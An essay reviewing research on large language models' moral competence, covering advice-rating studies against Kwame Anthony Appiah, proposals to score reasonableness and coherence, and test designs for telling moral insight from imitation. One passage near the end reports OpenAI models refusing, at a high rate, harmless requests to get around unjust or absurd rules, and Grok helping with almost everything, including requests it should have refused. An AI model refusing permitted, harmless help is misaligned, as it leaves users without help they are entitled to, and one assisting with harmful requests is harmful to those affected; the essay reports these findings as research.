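The best-known comparison with an expert is *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues. They compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

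The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people reading quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about at length. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this by also asking academics and clergy with expertise in ethics to judge the advice. They used 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of his replies as a guide to style. Without knowing the source, online participants preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's 60% of the time, and the experts did so 56% of the time. Only 11 experts made this choice, so their true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

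Style could explain some of these preferences. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this in reply to *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which American adults compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. Knowing the source also affects people's choices. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, 53% preferred Appiah's advice when they knew who had written each piece, and 46% when they didn't.

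Even if the styles matched perfectly, ratings would have a more basic limit, because raters can judge advice only by their own standards. Most raters in a slave-owning society would have marked down an adviser who told a plantation owner to free everyone he enslaved. High ratings are evidence that advice is clear, considerate and acceptable to the raters, but they can't show that the adviser's judgement is better than the raters' own.

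### Scoring reasonableness and consistency

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose that researchers stop scoring models against correct answers. Of the 69 studies of models' moral competence they reviewed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of the reference answer, and 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent.

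Their main objection to reference answers is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. Combining many people's answers doesn't solve the problem, because the result can contradict itself. Suppose three people agree that chicken farming is wrong if, and only if, chickens suffer on farms and their suffering outweighs the benefit of cheap meat. One person accepts both claims and concludes that chicken farming is wrong. Another accepts only the first claim and the third accepts only the second, so both conclude that it is not wrong. Each claim then has a two-to-one majority, but so does the view that chicken farming is not wrong. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

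Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect a model to be reasonable in the way people expect one another to be. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, have adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. They add that its reasons should actually produce its verdicts, which none of the 69 studies tested.

Lazar develops this view in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay. He defines competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, rather than as matching objectively right answers to dilemmas. He puts most weight on coherence, meaning that a model's judgements about different cases make sense together. His group tested this with sets of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. They had the model choose between each statement and the same unrelated alternative, and checked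 whether it chose the statements more often as the outcomes improved. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model scored 10%. Coherence across cases is better evidence that a model has a position than its argument about a single case, because it can easily produce a plausible argument for either side.

Lazar is optimistic about how models handle single cases, sometimes more than his evidence supports. He writes that models beat people, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant facts in written cases. But philosophers took part only in the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, where no model was significantly better at this than even the lay people. Lazar does concede that 12 cases were too few.

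Reasonableness is a sensible standard for a system that serves people with different values, but it can't identify a model that has recognized the moral errors of its time. Lazar describes reasonable answers as well argued and within a socially acceptable range. In 1800 that range included defending slavery in much of the world, and a demand for immediate abolition might have fallen outside it. A wider range would include more reformers, but also more people who are wrong. Lazar accepts that a harsh but consistent libertarian would count as reasonable. He still prefers that powerful AI systems act on principles that people with different values could accept, because the alternative is to build one contested view of the good into something more powerful than its users.

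### Telling moral insight from imitation

A model that condemned factory farming today would be repeating what campaigners have published for decades. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They recommend tests designed to expose imitation as well as tests that confirm competence. No study described here has run a full test of this kind on blind spots, but several designs are possible.

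The simplest way to test whether a model responds to reasons or copies a group would be to vary the facts and the group's opinion separately. A researcher could describe an unfamiliar practice, such as farming an invented animal, and change whether the animal can suffer. A model that responds to reasons should change its verdict. The researcher could then keep the facts fixed and say that activists, philosophers or most of the public oppose the practice. If the verdict changes to match the group's view, the model is copying the group. Invented cases matter because a model can learn a conclusion about pigs without learning to apply the argument elsewhere. The models that objected to harming dogs but wrote approvingly about slaughtering pigs did not apply a consistent standard even to familiar animals.

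Models trained only on old text offer a harder test. Researchers could choose 20 reforms that later generations accepted, such as votes for women, and 20 that they rejected, such as compulsory sterilisation, all of which had a few supporters in 1900. They would remove the reformers' own writings from the training text but keep ordinary descriptions of the practices and the moral principles that most people held at the time. A model that endorsed all 40 reforms would show only a general bias towards reform. If it endorsed 16 of the accepted reforms and 3 of the rejected ones, for reasons that fitted each case, copying a minority couldn't easily explain the result.

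Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, gives little reason to expect such an experiment to succeed. Its answers disparaged marriages between people of different races, even though some people at the time defended them. But Talkie is small and was not designed to reason about ethics. Any such experiment would also have to keep modern opinions out of post-training, and it would judge the model's answers by today's moral views, which is awkward when the aim is to find mistakes in those views.

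Willingness to question rules would be relevant too, because people who helped slaves escape often broke the law. A model that doesn't distinguish bad rules from good ones is also unlikely to identify a bad practice that everyone follows. Lazar's group asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed. Grok helped with almost everything, including many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of rule.

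For present-day practices, the most persuasive result would be for a model to produce an argument that neither reformers nor their critics had raised, and for it to change the minds of informed defenders of the practice who did not know its source. Imitation would be a poor explanation for that result. The defenders might still be wrong to change their minds, since a clever argument can persuade experts of something false. Researchers could guard against this by asking the same model for its best argument on the other side and checking whether it persuaded as many people.
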